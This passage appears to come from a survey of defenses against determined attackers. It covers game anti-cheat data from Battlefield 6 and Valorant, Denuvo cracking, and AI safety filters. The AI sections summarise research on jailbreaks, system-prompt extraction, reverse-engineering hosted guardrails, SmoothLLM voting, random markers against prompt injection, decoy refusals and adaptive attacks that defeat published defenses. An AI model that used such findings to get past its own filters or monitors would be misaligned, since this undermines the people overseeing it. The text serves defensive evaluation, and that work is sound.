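A company can also keep the information cheaters want off players' machines. Valorant's server does this with a system called Fog of War, which withholds an opponent's position until the player is about to see them. Paul Chamberlain described the design in detail when the game was new, but knowing the design doesn't let a cheat maker extract a position the server hasn't sent.

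The hard part was deciding when to send an opponent's position. Chamberlain's first version drew a line from the player's viewpoint to the center of each opponent. When a corner covered the center but left an arm showing, the opponent appeared too late or stayed invisible. He then tried ten lines per opponent and checked slightly ahead of the opponent's path to allow for movement and network delay. The final version also divides the map into small cells and calculates in advance which cells can be seen from each other. The server looks up the two players' cells and sends the position if any part of one is visible from any part of the other. This reduced the system's share of the server's working time from 50% in the first prototype to under 2%.

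Some information still leaks. The server has to send a position slightly early, so a wallhack may give a cheater a moment's warning. Bugs can reveal more, as when one character's ability left an inaudible sound playing in a loop, which made the server reveal that character far too often. Chamberlain found the bug because he was recording how often the server revealed each character in real matches.

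Chamberlain wrote that the system "drastically reduces" the time opponents' positions are available, but gave no figure for this or for its effect on cheating. Wallhacks did not disappear. Almost all the cheats that Collins and colleagues found on sale included one, and 17 of the cheats they followed were for Valorant. Fog of War also complicates their results, because making a wallhack less useful should reduce what players will pay for it, while making it harder to build should raise the price. The study left out server-side defenses, so it could not separate these effects.

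Other games use the same approach. *GAN-Aimbots* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2022) notes that World of Tanks does not send a player an enemy's location until that enemy is in the player's line of sight. Bungie's *Marathon* (2026), an article about the security of a new shooting game, explains that the game's server also withholds item locations and container contents. Bungie describes this openly but gives few details about the defenses on players' machines, because those details could help cheat makers defeat them.

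*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reproduces a comparison that supports this division. It rates each method from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Method | Resistance to tampering | Low processing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not trusting the player's machine | 4 | 2 |
| Statistical detection on the server | 3 | 4 |
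| Kernel driver | 3 | 4 |
| Encrypting the game's code | 2 | 2 |
| Obfuscating its memory | 2 | 2 |
| Detecting known cheat programs | 1 | 4 |

These ratings are one person's judgments from a 2020 master's thesis, not measurements of commercial games. The top rating is based partly on a simple number-guessing game. In the original version, the player's machine sent the result to the server, so a player could cheat by altering one message. This stopped working once the server determined the result itself. The review's summary rates kernel drivers highest for detection, but it draws partly on Collins and colleagues' tests, so it isn't independent support for those tests.

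Withholding data can't stop every cheat, because the player has to see an opponent to shoot, and an aimbot or pixelbot can then use the same information. Servers can instead look for signs of cheating in the player's actions, which a cheat must affect to be useful. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects aiming cheats from just two measurements, the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. Its method and data are public, so the system does not depend on a secret design, but cheat makers can test against it in private.

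Statistical detection also risks punishing honest players. Alangari and Alharbi cite a research system that detected aimbots with 98.9% accuracy. If that rate applied equally to cheaters and honest players, and 1% of players cheated, slightly more than half the players it flagged would be innocent. A company would need more evidence before banning anyone, and collecting it would give cheaters more time to play.

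## Field records: games followed over weeks and months

Collins and colleagues checked cheats for 37 days, too short a time to show how a defense fares after a company changes it. Electronic Arts (EA) has published estimates of cheating in its shooting game Battlefield 6 since the game's release in October 2025. EA also dates many of its changes to the game's defenses, so the estimates provide a rare record of defenses weakening and being renewed in one game.

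### What EA counts

EA's match infection rate is the estimated share of matches affected by at least one cheater. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) explains that a match counts if it includes a confirmed cheater or someone EA suspects, even if the grounds for suspicion, such as player reports or social media footage, are too weak for a ban. EA revises the rate as it learns more. It first put the rate for 31 December at 3.09%, then lowered that figure to 2.28% a month later.

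PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* questioned how EA can count cheaters it hasn't caught. Counting suspected cheaters helps, but the rate still misses those who leave no trace and don't annoy other players. Better detection can also raise the rate. EA attributed part of January's rise to newly being able to detect six "stealth" cheats, which are designed not to attract attention.

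The table gives the figures from EA's monthly reports. The July to September figures come from three articles, beginning with Kicevski's *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* (2026).

| Month | Start | Highs and lows | End | Cheating attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | About 2% (launch week) | 2.58% on 28 November | – | 2.39 million by late November |
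| December | 2.53% | Low of 2.03% | 3.09% | 580,389 |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | – | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| February | 3.72% | 5.01% on the 15th, 2.30% on the 25th | – | 256,263 |
| March | 2.53% | 3.27% on the 30th | 2.97% | 333,832 |
| April | 2.39% | 4.95% on the 19th | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on the 11th, 3.14% on the 19th | 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on the 11th, 5.88% on the 24th | 6.59% | 226,592 |
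| July (new method) | 4.62% | 5.74% on the 13th–15th, 4.86% on the 20th | 4.76% | 277,649 |
| August (new method) | 4.64% | 2.89% on the 25th | 3.24% | 327,756 |
| September (new method) | 3.51% | 3.64% on the 2nd, 3.27% on the 10th | 3.41% | 439,945 |

Most of the jumps between the end of one month and the start of the next are revisions. EA gave a low of 2.30% for 25 March, which contradicts its statement that the month's low was 2.53%. The 2.30% figure is probably left over from February's report.

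The number of blocked attempts is a poor guide to how much cheating gets through. EA blocked the fewest attempts in April, when the cheating rate doubled in under three weeks, perhaps because its detections were missing more cheats. In September it blocked more attempts than in any month since December, while the cheating rate stayed fairly low.

Cheat sellers' troubles are not a much better guide. In June, 107 of the 112 cheat products, sellers and related groups that EA was tracking had reported problems, yet the rate reached its highest point that month. A single failed feature counted as a problem, and customers could switch to a cheat that still worked. By April, 116 of the 226 operations that EA had been tracking had been offline long enough for EA to consider them inactive, but the rest still met the demand.

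### Two releases of new detections

EA saves up new detections and releases many of them around the start of a season, when the game gets new content and cheaters become more active. The rate peaked at 5.01% on 15 February. According to EA, new detections and faster bans then began to take effect. Ten days after the peak, the rate was 2.30%. A new season can also lower the rate by bringing back honest players. They may have added to this fall, but they can't have started it, because PlayStation Blog's *Battlefield 6 and Redsec Season 2 begins Feb 17* dates the season's start to two days after the peak.

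In March, EA went back to saving up detections and released only a few, aimed at particular cheats. Because the defense stayed nearly the same for some weeks, this period shows decay more clearly than any other in the series. By EA's revised figures, the rate was still only 2.39% on 1 April, five weeks after the low, but it climbed to 4.95% by 19 April. The February release seems to have worked well for more than a month and then lost almost all of its effect in less than three weeks.

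EA prepared a larger release for Season 3. Its staff studied private cheating communities from the inside and held back finished detections to keep what EA later called "the element of surprise". EA turned everything on on 12 May, when the game's first ranked matches began. The release included new models to detect automated accounts and players who sabotage their own teams.

EA still issues some bans in waves, but it acknowledged that waiting lets cheaters spoil more matches. It now bans a flagged player at once if the player also passes certain thresholds for activity, reports or game statistics. This should reveal less than banning every flagged player immediately, because a cheat maker can't be sure whether EA detected the cheat or the customer used it too blatantly.

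The rate fell from 5.61% on 11 May to 3.14% on 19 May, a drop of 44%. By then, EA saw most cheat makers switching to a workaround for some of the new features. The requirements for Battlefield 6 include a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that helps a computer prove which software it started with. Cheat makers imitated the chip or made the computer falsely report that it met the requirement. Over the next twelve days, the rate rose to 5.09%, reversing about four-fifths of the drop. If it moved steadily between these dates, it averaged about 4.2% from 11 to 31 May, a quarter below its starting level. EA had spent about two months building up the detections.

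The May gains disappeared much faster than the February ones. Faking the chip was already a known technique, which EA had tolerated because some motherboards supported the chip badly and strict checks would have locked out honest players. Cheat makers only had to adopt a method that already worked, and ranked play gave their customers more reason to want it. They may also have carried over what they learned in February, but two releases are too few to show that they were getting faster in general.

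Ranked play also makes the release's effect hard to measure. EA expected competition to attract cheaters, which would have raised the rate and hidden some of the benefit, but a new season also brings in honest players, who would have lowered the rate. EA also did not test whether releasing the detections together worked better than releasing each one when it was ready.

### A gap that stayed open for three months

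EA announced on 1 June that it would strictly enforce the chip requirement. In July it began warning players who didn't comply but still let them join matches, according to EA_Rtas, in *[BFComms] TPM 2.0 Compliance Warning Now Live*. On 28 August it announced that enforcement would start that day, 101 days after it had seen most cheat makers switch.

If finding this bypass took a week and closing it took 101 days, it worked for 94% of those 108 days. Closing it took that long because EA was waiting for motherboard makers to fix their products and for honest players to install the fixes, not because attackers kept the bypass secret. EA knew about it from the start and accepted that the rate would climb in the meantime.

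EA estimated that enforcement would affect 1.24% of active accounts, and it linked most of these to faked hardware, bots or cheating. If only half of those accounts cheated and they were spread evenly over all matches, a cheater would turn up in 9.5% of 16-player matches and about a third of 64-player ones, well above EA's highest estimate of the infection rate. The difference may partly be because EA bans most cheaters within their first few matches or hours, so they play much less than other people. The infection rate may also miss many cheaters.

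In the same announcement, EA changed how it calculates the rate. The rate had been rising steadily, which did not match anything EA knew about cheaters or their tools. EA traced the rise to reports against honest but highly skilled players, especially in vehicles. It now leaves out players with a long history of reports if they have triggered no other signal and have repeatedly passed manual review. This lowered the figure for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%, so almost a third of the original rate may have come from wrongly suspected players.

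This weakens the account of what happened in May. EA blamed fake chips for the rise after 19 May before it announced the problem with reports. Some of that rise may have come from players in the new ranked matches accusing one another more often. The fall from 11 to 19 May is harder to explain by false reports, since more of them would have pushed the rate up.

In August the rate fell from 4.64% to 2.89%, but the timing casts doubt on the chip requirement as the cause. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*, dates the low to 25 August, three days before EA announced enforcement. In an article on July, Kicevski describes enforcement as active as of 31 August, which would make the gap longer. The warnings that started in July may have persuaded some cheaters to stop early, but the rate ended that month slightly higher than it began.

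Any benefit from enforcement would have to show up later. The rate rose to 3.64% by 2 September and then stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% for the rest of the month, the narrowest range in the series. The rate had moved by more than a point in July under the same new method, so the method doesn't explain this steadiness. Closing off the chip bypass may have prevented the usual rebound, but *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA credited detections it had added during the season. One steady month is also weak evidence of lasting protection, since the February gains had held for five weeks before they collapsed.

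### What hardware requirements add

Battlefield 6 also requires Secure Boot, a feature that lets a computer start only with software that a trusted company has signed. AntiCheatWard, in *[UPDATE] Battlefield 6 Update*, explained for EA's anti-cheat team that the team can trust certain signals only when Secure Boot is on. Without it, a cheat might load before the anti-cheat and falsify the information the anti-cheat receives. EA_Leeuw, in *Battlefield 6*, conceded that cheat makers can get around Secure Boot but argued that doing so leaves signs that EA can detect.

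During the game's public test before release, the share of players with Secure Boot turned on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of matches affected by cheaters fell from 6.9% to about 2%. EA was also adjusting its detections at the time, so the Secure Boot requirement may have caused only part of the drop.

Other companies have adopted similar rules. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for the chip, reports that Call of Duty's anti-cheat team announced hardware-level checks in August 2025. On 19 February, Epic Games extended its requirements to every Fortnite tournament on PC. Players need Secure Boot, the security chip and IOMMU, a feature that controls how devices inside the computer reach its memory. The IOMMU requirement is aimed at cheats that use plug-in cards. Epic estimated that about 95% of Fortnite's PC players could probably meet the requirements without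 new hardware.

EA has listed two further Windows security features as requirements since launch but has not enforced them, so they have stopped nobody. It is considering enforcing them only for suspicious players or in ranked matches, which would inconvenience fewer honest players.

### What a few weeks are worth to a publisher

Copy protection for new games can be worth buying even if everyone expects it to fail. Denuvo, the best-known product, makes a game check that the player has a valid copy. Antipov's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* describes it as layers of obfuscation rather than one secret technique. Someone who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of other checks and false branches. People who remove such protection are called crackers, and they are man-at-the-end attackers.

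William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated what the delay is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke some of these games within days and others much later or not at all. He estimated the effect of piracy using "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in words quoted by TweakTown. If the timing of cracks is largely random, the earnings of games that are still protected show roughly what the cracked games would have earned had they stayed protected.

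Volckmann estimated revenue from the number of players and user reviews because he had no sales records. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* puts the loss at 20% of revenue for a game cracked in its first week and 5% for one cracked after six weeks. After twelve weeks, according to heise online's *Games*, a crack makes practically no difference because the game earns so little by then. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19%, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

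For a game that would earn $50 million without piracy, a crack in the first week would cost $10 million and one after six weeks $2.5 million. Those five extra weeks would be worth about $7.5 million, even if the protection was certain to be cracked eventually. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with little loss, and might gain some customers who dislike Denuvo. Square Enix already often removes it about six months after release to save on license fees, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

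The estimate is reliable only if the timing of cracks is close to random. The comparison understates the loss from piracy if crackers go first for games that are selling unusually well, and overstates it if publishers put less effort into protecting games they expect to sell badly. The study also compares Denuvo games only with one another, so it doesn't count customers who refuse to buy any game that uses Denuvo.

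### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo has recently failed to last twelve weeks on some new games. InternetUA reports that the cracker voices38 took about a month to break Capcom's *Pragmata*, and that *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale. If Volckmann's estimates still apply, and the loss shrinks steadily between the first week and the sixth, *Pragmata* would have lost about 10% of its revenue and *LEGO Batman* the full 20%. These two games don't show how long Denuvo typically lasts, since games that stay protected get less news coverage.

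Cracked versions of six older games appeared within about a day in early September. Voices38 was responsible for five of them, after a 21-day pause, and Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, thought the cracker's tools had become highly effective. One of the six, *Mortal Kombat 1*, had come out in 2023, so its publisher probably lost very little. The greater risk is to future games, because crackers can improve their tools on old games and then use them on a new release in its first week, when a crack costs the publisher the most.

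A second method avoids much of the obfuscation. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to make Denuvo's checks pass without removing them. As with the automated attacks in the 2021 WhibOx contest, an attacker doesn't need to understand all of the hidden code. But people who play the pirated game have to turn off some of Windows' security features, which leaves their computers less secure.

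Denuvo has also gone to court. On 18 September, VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported the lawsuit against voices38. Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a group that had bypassed Denuvo in dozens of games had shut down, and that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Until recently, pirates had depended almost entirely on voices38 for full cracks. When so few people can do the work, scaring off one or two might delay future cracks more than another layer of obfuscation would, though it can't remove the cracks people have already copied.

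### Sales fade, but matches continue

Copy protection and anti-cheat need to last for different lengths of time. If Denuvo holds for twelve weeks, it protects most of the revenue that piracy could take. A cheater can spoil a Battlefield 6 match just as badly in the game's eleventh month as in its first. EA therefore needs to keep the infection rate low for as long as people play, and delaying the first working cheat would help it much less than delaying the first crack helps a publisher that uses Denuvo.

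EA can require every player to install an update before the next match, which may disable a cheat for all its users at once. Denuvo can't disable a cracked game, which keeps working on any computer that has a copy. It can improve its protection for the next game, but crackers also reuse their tools.

EA has to release new detections at least as fast as the old ones lose their effect. The May release took about two months to prepare and kept the rate below its earlier peak for about three weeks. If later releases took as long to prepare and lasted no longer, and EA released nothing in between, players would benefit only about a third of the time.

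## AI safety filters: laboratory tests of secrecy and randomness

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the safety filter for every user at once, as EA can with its anti-cheat, and can read every attempt to get past the filter. Attackers want a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. They see only the service's responses, and researchers have tested several ways to make those responses less useful to them.

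### What a company can hide or vary

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. If either filter flags the text as harmful, the service sends a refusal instead. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and it often has written instructions that users don't see. Most filters are trained models that score how harmful a text seems and block it if the score passes a threshold.

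| What the company can hide or vary | Type of protection | Work needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Secret design | Retraining and retesting |
| The threshold | Secret design | Changing one number, though a stricter one blocks more honest users |
| The model's instructions | Secret design | Rewriting and retesting |
| The reason for a refusal | Hidden feedback | None |
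| Small changes to the user's message | Randomized defense | None, because software makes new ones each time |
| Which filter or model handles a request | Randomized defense | None, once the company has built several |

AI models' instructions seem hard to keep secret. *Just Ask* (2026) reports a test in which attackers tried to recover the instructions of four leading models. Scores measured how closely the recovered text matched the original meaning, and the average was 0.719 with no protection. Telling the models not to reveal their instructions lowered the average by only 6%, and one model leaked slightly more. Giving the models a full description of the known attack techniques lowered the average to 0.587. No model's score fell below 0.5, so a company should probably expect attackers to learn at least the gist of its instructions.

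### Hosted filters and open ones

Some developers publish their filters' weights. Anyone who downloads such a filter has the same access as a man-at-the-end attacker and can see every score and calculate which changes to an input would lower it. If a company protects its service with a published filter, attackers can test inputs on their own copy and send the company only those that worked. Malware writers do the same with antivirus software that runs offline.

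A hosted filter is more like an antivirus check in the cloud. Attackers can only probe it, and the company can ban them, limit their attempts or learn from what they send. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that automates this learning by turning the jailbreak attempts it observes into written rules and applying them to later requests.

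Attackers can still learn about a hidden filter from its responses. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders with modest resources could build a close imitation of such a filter. They can then practice attacks on the imitation in private, almost as if the company had published the original. The paper suggests watching for suspicious patterns of queries, giving less informative replies to the users who send them, and changing the filter's policy over time.

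Late detection also helps less here than in games. EA can disable a cheat after it has worked for a week, but an AI company can't take back harmful instructions that its model has already given.

### A warning from image recognition

Researchers had reason to distrust some of these ideas before language models were widely used. An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, and an attacker can make it give a wrong answer by changing the pixels slightly. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change would affect the answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defenses relied on making this calculation fail. Attacks designed with the defense in mind could still make the classifiers give wrong answers.

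Random noise can cause gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that defenses that add noise often owe most of their apparent strength to this obfuscation. They also warned that a popular checklist of five warning signs cannot settle whether a defense obfuscates gradients.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) went further in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advising designers to avoid randomness where possible if attackers have full access to the defense. Randomness can help attackers who keep retrying, as with the five detectors earlier, and it makes a defense harder to test. They found that removing it simplified testing and did not weaken truly robust defenses.

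### Voting on altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a randomized defense for language models against jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. An automated search for such a string took about 256,000 queries, but randomly changing a tenth of the string's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge program checks whether each answer looks like a successful jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from whichever group is in the majority, the apparent jailbreaks or the rest.

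The judge can simply check whether the answer begins by agreeing to help. That check alone couldn't distinguish a harmful request from an honest one. The vote helps because an honest request usually still makes sense with a few typing errors, while a fragile jailbreak stops working and the model refuses most of the copies.

If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability *α*, the chance that at least half of *N* copies do so is

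Σ C(*N*,*t*) *α*^*t* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

With five copies and an *α* of 0.8, the chances that exactly three, four or five copies defeat the attack are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 0.94. Voting can also hurt the defender.

| Chance that one altered copy defeats the attack | With five copies | With eleven copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
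| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The formula is sound because the defender makes the random changes independently. But *α* depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that changing some fixed number of characters in the added string always defeats the attack. That was close to true of the strings they studied, which came from a search that did not account for SmoothLLM. An attack that survives most of the changes would push *α* below one half, and extra copies would then help the attacker.

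The test results fit this explanation. Attacks with odd strings had succeeded 98% of the time on one model and 51% on another. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. A different attack has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary sentences, which still work with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved that attack's success rate on two of the models, but cut it by a factor of 29 on a third.

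Robey and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the original. But the adapted attack still searched for odd strings, and it used gradients from a simplified stand-in for the defense. Given Athalye and colleagues' findings, the failure of one gradient-based attack is weak evidence that others would fail. A 2025 follow-up, *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, looks for a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

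The model has to answer every copy, so ten copies need about ten times as much computing. The protection also makes answers to ordinary users worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, one model's score on a standard set of questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Random markers around untrusted text

Other randomized defenses address prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an AI agent reads divert it from its task. An agent asked to summarize a web page might follow a command on the page instead. One precaution is to put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the markers never change, an attacker who learns them can write text that seems to be outside the markers.

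Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, had the agent pick a random pair of markers for each request. They assumed that an attacker may know the whole list of *n* pairs but not which pair the agent has picked. If a correct guess always succeeds and a wrong one succeeds with probability *p*, the attack works with probability

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *p*.

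Wang and colleagues' final list had 84 pairs of markers, with *p* averaging at most 5%. That gives an attacker about a 6% chance of success, and even an endless list could reduce it only to 5%. The remaining risk comes from attacks that work whatever the markers are, which Evans and colleagues called circumvention attacks. Wang and colleagues estimated *p* from variants of 20 known attacks, so an adaptive attacker might raise it considerably.

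Wang and colleagues tested the defense with 1,200 fixed attacks, which succeeded between 1.8% and 8.2% of the time, depending on the model. The defense added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. Its effectiveness also depended on how the instructions about the markers were worded. In a separate test of five wordings, attackers succeeded 21% of the time with the best and 95% with the worst, although the list of markers was the same. The team left adaptive attacks for later work.

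Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, made this a fuller moving-target defense by generating a new pair for every request, since an agent with a fixed list will eventually reuse a pair that has leaked. On one model, a particular attack's successes fell from 88 in 100 attempts to 38. On a second model they fell from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance. The extra delay was negligible, and answers to 100 ordinary requests were no worse.

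Renewal probably did not cause the improvement. The attacks were fixed texts that made no use of leaked markers, and no markers leaked in those runs. The new markers' format may explain the improvement, because they were all long and carried the labels "BEGIN" and "END", features that Wang and colleagues had already found to work well. A better test would be to give attackers the markers from one request and check whether that helped them with the next.

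Another of Dorzhiev and Liu's attacks asked the model to repeat its markers, and the model did so every time. An attacker could save markers from a fixed list and use them in later requests, but saved markers are useless if each request gets new ones. This is the main argument for changing them, although nobody has measured the benefit.

### Picking a model at random

A service could also choose at random which model handles each request. A benchmark of AI agents in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) suggests what this might achieve. AI attackers beat three leading models in 0–1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9–16.8% within 15 attempts.

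They then replayed 62 successful series of attacks. A series worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on a different one, for an average of 30% across all three models. Choosing a model at random would therefore cut the chance of success by more than half for an attacker with one saved series.

Choosing a model at random looks worse when attackers can adapt to whichever model they get, because they sometimes get the weakest one. The last column of this table averages the results for two of the scenarios.

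| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a password secret | 50% | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Resist a false claim of authority | 0% | 2% | 43% | 15% |

A company that knew these attack success rates would do better to use Gemini for the first task and Claude for the second, or GPT-5.4 for both. As with the guard and the thief, randomizing helps only if the odds are well chosen. Jain and colleagues did not test a random choice, and their attackers had not prepared for one.

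### Refusals that look like successes

When a filter refuses a request, the attacker learns that the attempt failed and can change it. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, illustrated this with an automated attacker facing an input filter. Of 100 successful attacks, 12 had worked at the first step, 36 by the third and all 100 by the fifth. The count reaches 100 because they included only attacks that eventually succeeded. They had no comparison group of attackers who could not see the refusals, so the later successes could reflect learning, extra attempts or both.

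The ProAct defense replaces refusals with decoys. When the model refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like the forbidden answer, for example a string of symbols that supposedly encodes it. A third model checks whether the reply is convincing and returns it for revision if not. An automated attacker that scores the decoy as a success stops searching.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models against four automated attack methods. On average, it lowered attack success by 11 percentage points on the model that was already most resistant and by 61 points on the model it helped most. The method that was hardest to stop, which uses long conversations, still succeeded 74–80% of the time on three of the models in one set of tests. ProAct worked best when combined with an output filter. On one model, the filter alone let through 8–26% of these long-conversation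 attacks, and adding ProAct's decoys reduced this to 0–2%.

The decoys added about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) to the processing of an ordinary request and about 2,300 to that of an attack. Scores on a test of following instructions did not change, but this is little evidence of how the decoys affect honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses. ProAct may give these users a convincing fake answer, which could waste their time or mislead them, instead of a refusal, after which they could rephrase the question.

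Two related designs use decoys to gain information or time. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a bait model that gives vague replies and asks follow-up questions to get attackers to reveal what they want. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a group of AI agents, one of which keeps attackers believing they are close to success.

Zhao and colleagues report no test with attackers who knew about the decoys. Such attackers would have reason to keep trying after an apparent success, and whether they could recognize a real one depends on what they asked for. Someone who asked for a computer program can test it by running it, but a novice may be unable to judge an answer about chemistry. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, because professional hackers still fell for network decoys after a warning. However, those hackers were humans with only one day,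 while an automated attacker can check its results as many times as its owner is willing to pay for.

### Changing only what the attacker knows

Most tests of these defenses use attackers who know nothing about them. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a rule-based filter, is unusually explicit about this. It distinguishes attackers who don't know a defense exists, those who know it exists, and those who know its rule. It reports tests against only the first group and claims no protection against the third.

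Attackers who do adapt have been far more successful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks that got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported almost no successful attacks. For some filters, the automated attackers could see the filter's score, which a hosted service can hide. But human attackers succeeded in every case, even with limited information. The 12 defenses did not include SmoothLLM, ProAct or Wang and colleagues' random markers, so the result is stronger evidence against untested defenses in general than against randomness.

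Three experiments come closer to measuring the value of secrecy, because they compare attackers who differ mainly in what they know.

| Source | What some attackers lacked | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Knowledge of how one defense works | 76% | 95% |
| *Persona Guardrail* | The filter's list of permitted purposes | 10% or less | Under 15% |
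| Jain and colleagues | A record of earlier attempts and replies | 0 of 36 | 13 of 36 |

The defense in the first row relied on hiding a prompt from attackers, but secrecy stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a commercial-grade filter and tests it against several AI models acting as attackers. Attackers that knew which model the filter used did no better than those that knew only that there was a filter. Seeing the filter's list of permitted purposes helped attackers most, but the filter still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable one. Most of the filter's strength therefore seems not to depend on secrecy. However, the designers ran these tests themselves, and Nasr and colleagues' results show how much a more determined attacker can change such figures.

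The third comparison shows the largest effect. Both groups in Jain and colleagues' experiment had 15 attempts, so the difference came from learning, not extra chances. But a company can't copy this result by hiding the reason for a refusal, because the attackers without a record had also forgotten their own earlier attempts, and real attackers can keep notes. The other group also learned whether each attempt had succeeded, which real attackers can't always tell. An experiment that let attackers remember their attempts but withheld some of the replies would better estimate how much hiding feedback helps.

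The company can also keep a record of earlier attempts. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model treated every attempt as a new conversation, and 17 of 54 when it had a record of the earlier ones. Attackers whose instructions were adapted to a defender with such a record won only eight. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, but the service has to recognize attempts from the same person, who may have several accounts.

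### Taking turns

These experiments all kept the defense's design fixed. *FORK* (2026) instead reports an experiment in which a filter and an AI attacker took turns improving, with four updates each. The attacker read every refusal. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded within five attempts, averaged over all versions of the attacker.

| Version of the filter | Average attack success |
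|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% |
| After one update | 36.5% |
| After two updates | 32.7% |
| After three or four updates | Between 32.7% and 37.5% |

Only the first two filter updates improved the defense. After each of the first three, the attacker's next update regained between 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points against the new version. The system completed 82–86% of ordinary tasks throughout, so the filter's gains did not come from blocking more legitimate requests.

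The filter's third update did worst against an older version of the attacker, from before its second update, so a company that tests each new filter only against the latest attacks could miss an old weakness. These results come from the same 65 cases that the filter and the attacker had trained on, and attackers might do better or worse on new ones.

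## AI safety filters in service: time to break, repair and disclosure

Attackers in laboratory studies usually get a few attempts each, but people attacking a public AI service can keep going for weeks. Companies and governments therefore have skilled testers attack filters for hundreds or thousands of hours. The testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field, such as biological weapons. A universal jailbreak would help an amateur far more than a narrower one, which may yield only one answer. A complicated process requires many correct answers, and an amateur couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

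### A filter trained from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually full results for its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers, and software translates, rewords and disguises them to make more. One filter trained on these examples checks the user's message. Another checks the answer as the protected model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

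The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unfiltered model.

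That version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical filter, which raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this filter, compared with 14% without it. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, not this one.

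### Four versions under attack

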